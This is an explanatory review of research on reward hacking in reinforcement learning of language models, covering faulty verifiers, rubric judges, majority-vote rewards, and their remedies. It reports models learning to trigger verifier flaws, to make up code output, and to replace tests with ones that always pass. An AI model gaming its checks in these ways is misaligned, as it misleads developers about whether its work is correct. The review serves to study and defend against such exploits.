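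*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested verifier errors that a generator can learn to trigger. The researchers trained small models on sums with decimals, using a verifier that also accepted any response containing a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the resulting accuracies as 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the sum, but when the word was "python", the model learned to write code and make up the code's output.

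Egashira and colleagues also found that some rare errors disappear. When they planted rare three-word patterns, those that tended to accompany correct answers spread, while those that accompanied wrong answers became rarer. An exploit can therefore disappear even when the idealised rule predicts that it will spread. The initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer did more harm than one that accepted them on both sides, although it initially accepted fewer wrong answers.

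### When an update favours exploits

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derived a condition for exploits to gain on correct answers, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct response. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are exploits. Let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which to change the model's parameters to make exploits, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. Exploits gain when

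(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct responses over rejected ones also favours exploits over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and for fixed directions it grows with q, so exploits can reinforce their own growth.

A simple case shows why the first term matters for rare exploits. Suppose there is one response of each kind, each with its own parameter. The first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so the exploit gains only if it makes up more than half of the accepted responses. A rarer exploit can gain only if the first term is larger than −1, for instance because the exploit shares a format with correct answers. This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare patterns spread when they accompany correct answers.

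Moya and colleagues also prove that it is impossible to tell from training records alone whether exploits exist. They compare two worlds with the same prompts, responses and verdicts, where every accepted response is correct in one and some are exploits in the other. Training proceeds identically in both, so no monitor that sees only the records can tell them apart. Adding vote counts would not help, because they come from the same responses. A vote is useful only if the developer has some other reason to believe that correct answers are more common.

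In one experiment, a small Qwen model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The model started from a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% exploits and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

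The team then audited a random quarter of the accepted responses. They used the exploits they found to adjust each update, keeping only the part of the adjustment that would not slow the rise in acceptance. Accuracy reached 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted response. Audits that miss a type of exploit would give weaker protection.

### Rewards from a rubric

A similar gap between reward and quality appears when questions have no exact answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A model judge decided which of the criteria in a question's rubric each response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger judges from different companies assessed the same responses but had no part in training.

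With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

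The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, and made them in similar proportions. GPT-4o-mini made them about seven times as often as the other judge. A second judge of the same type might therefore miss many of the same exploits.

A better judge also cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Judges who did not see the rubric still preferred the original model's responses to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

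### Exploits in the training data

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the first case in the calculation, where a developer trains on everything that passes. Models had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but they could also edit the file that tested their solution. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 example solutions, and the team kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were exploits. Every exploit in this task changes either the tests or the problem, so a simple comparison with the original files would have caught them all.

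Before this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to exploit the tests during reinforcement learning. The team fine-tuned the other six on the filtered examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. Exploit rates for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B then peaked at 80% to 90%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed near zero. When the team removed the exploits from the examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the problems without exploiting the tests.

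Training also made the exploits more alike. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's exploits replaced the test with one that always passes. Exploits that are varied before training may therefore not stay varied.

Training on *Countdown-Code* also made exploits more common on other tasks. On HumanEval, a model judge flagged 4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions as exploits before the training and 41% after it. The idealised calculation leaves out this effect because it treats each problem separately. A vote might remove an exploit on one problem, only for training on another problem, where the exploit wins the vote, to bring it back.

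### Using the vote as the reward

Test-time reinforcement learning trains the generator without known correct answers. The generator answers each problem many times, and every response that matches the most common answer gets a reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a loop in which rewarding a wrong answer that won the vote makes it more common, which strengthens its lead in the next vote.

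The method can still work well. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start of training, only 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because most wrong responses did not match the wrong majority answer and so rightly got no reward. This protection depends on wrong responses giving different answers from one another.

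Longer training can reverse the gains. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising. Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how this training can eliminate correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, its models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

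*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 32 responses, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 are correct and four give other wrong answers. Under GRPO, each of the 18 gets an advantage of about +0.9 and each of the others about −1.1, so the update makes the correct answer less likely.

The team checked the rewards while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 problems. About 94% to 95% of rewards were correct in both the first and last parts of the run. In the last part, 82% of the errors were rewards for wrong responses, the kind of error that reinforces mistakes.

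One remedy is to skip problems where the vote is close. Shen and colleagues tested this on 92,160 saved responses and compared it with *TRUER*, which uses a separate verifier trained on problems with known answers. If that verifier rejects the most common answer, it checks the second most common. If it accepts neither, no response gets a reward. A group of responses is useful for training only if some get a reward and others do not.

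| Rule | Wrong rewards removed | Correct rewards kept | Useful groups kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote margin of 8 | 67.6% | 95.6% | 71% |
| Vote margin of 10 | 74.7% | 93.9% | 67% |
| Vote margin of 12 | 76.9% | 92.1% | 64% |
| At least 24 of 32 votes | 87.6% | 77.2% | 46% |
| *TRUER* | 73.1% | 97.9% | 82% |

Even requiring 24 votes left 496 wrong rewards, because a margin does not filter out a wrong answer that most samples share. On one problem, the correct answer was 1 and a common mistake gave 3. After training on majority votes, the model answered 3 in all 32 samples. After training with *TRUER*, which rewarded the correct minority answer three times early in training, 24 of the 32 samples were correct.

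*TRUER* beat majority-vote training in all nine combinations of model, verifier and task, although most had only one training run. The gain in single-sample accuracy was 0.8 points for the model in the table and 10.8 for Llama-3.1-8B on AMC problems. The second check was less reliable than the first, accepting 48 correct alternatives and 25 wrong ones.

A weak verifier may be more useful for weighting votes than for filtering them. Gupta and Joshi describe how *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* used a verifier that was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted. Training that gave those answers extra weight in the vote beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the other answers hurt performance.

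### Better samples, worse votes

Training can weaken a vote even when the rewards are accurate. *Adapter Thickets* trained four models on 2,000 MATH problems, checking each final answer against the known one. The table compares votes among 160 responses on five sets of mathematics and logic problems. For the last column, the team divided the same training data among 16 separately trained copies, each supplying ten votes.

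| Model | Gain in single-sample accuracy | Vote, untrained | Vote, fully trained | Vote, 16 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

Full training made single samples more accurate on every model, but three of the four then did worse in a vote than before training. The samples increasingly made the same mistakes. For Llama, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46 during training, and voting accuracy peaked at 58.5% a quarter of the way through. The size of the drop in voting accuracy is uncertain for some models. The 3B model's result, for example, had a standard deviation of 5.1 points across three runs.

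The fully trained models also produced the pool of answers for which confidence filtering brought no gain in the earlier experiment. The team attributes this to the models producing few dissenting answers for a filter to favour.

With 16 votes, the fully trained models matched the untrained ones on average, but with 160 they were 2.6 points behind. Stopping training early worked about as well as dividing the data among two or four copies of the model, but the best stopping point varied by model. A developer who plans to use a vote should therefore choose the stopping point by the accuracy of the vote, not of single samples.

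### Checking the generator after each round

The final check needs a verifier that had no part in training, because the training reward can keep rising after other measures decline. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the training reward always peaked at or near the end, well after their panel's scores had peaked. The model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

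A verifier kept out of training can still miss exploits. Gupta and Joshi describe models that learned to fool the judges used in training and also fooled a separate judge used only for evaluation. The final verifier should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as new tests or expert review. If developers use it repeatedly to choose between versions, they may select for its mistakes, so they need fresh checks for the last decision.

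Using a trusted verifier for part of the training can help, but the faulty verifier used for the rest may still become useless as a filter. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a faulty verifier and an accurate one. Using the accurate one every tenth step largely prevented the milder failures, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. In most cases, the models still learned to trigger the fault in nearly every response, so the faulty verifier accepted almost everything, right or wrong.

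Developers should also re-measure the exploit frequency and both acceptance rates after each round, using the new generator's own samples. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a verifier's error rates at both the start and the end of training. Under the idealised rule, exploits make up 1.5% of accepted candidates before training and 5.0% after ten rounds. A developer who checked 59 accepted candidates would have a 58% chance of finding at least one exploit before training and a 95% chance after ten rounds. The correct answer still wins the vote easily after ten rounds, so the developer can return to an earlier generator or remove the exploits from the training data before an exploit wins the vote.
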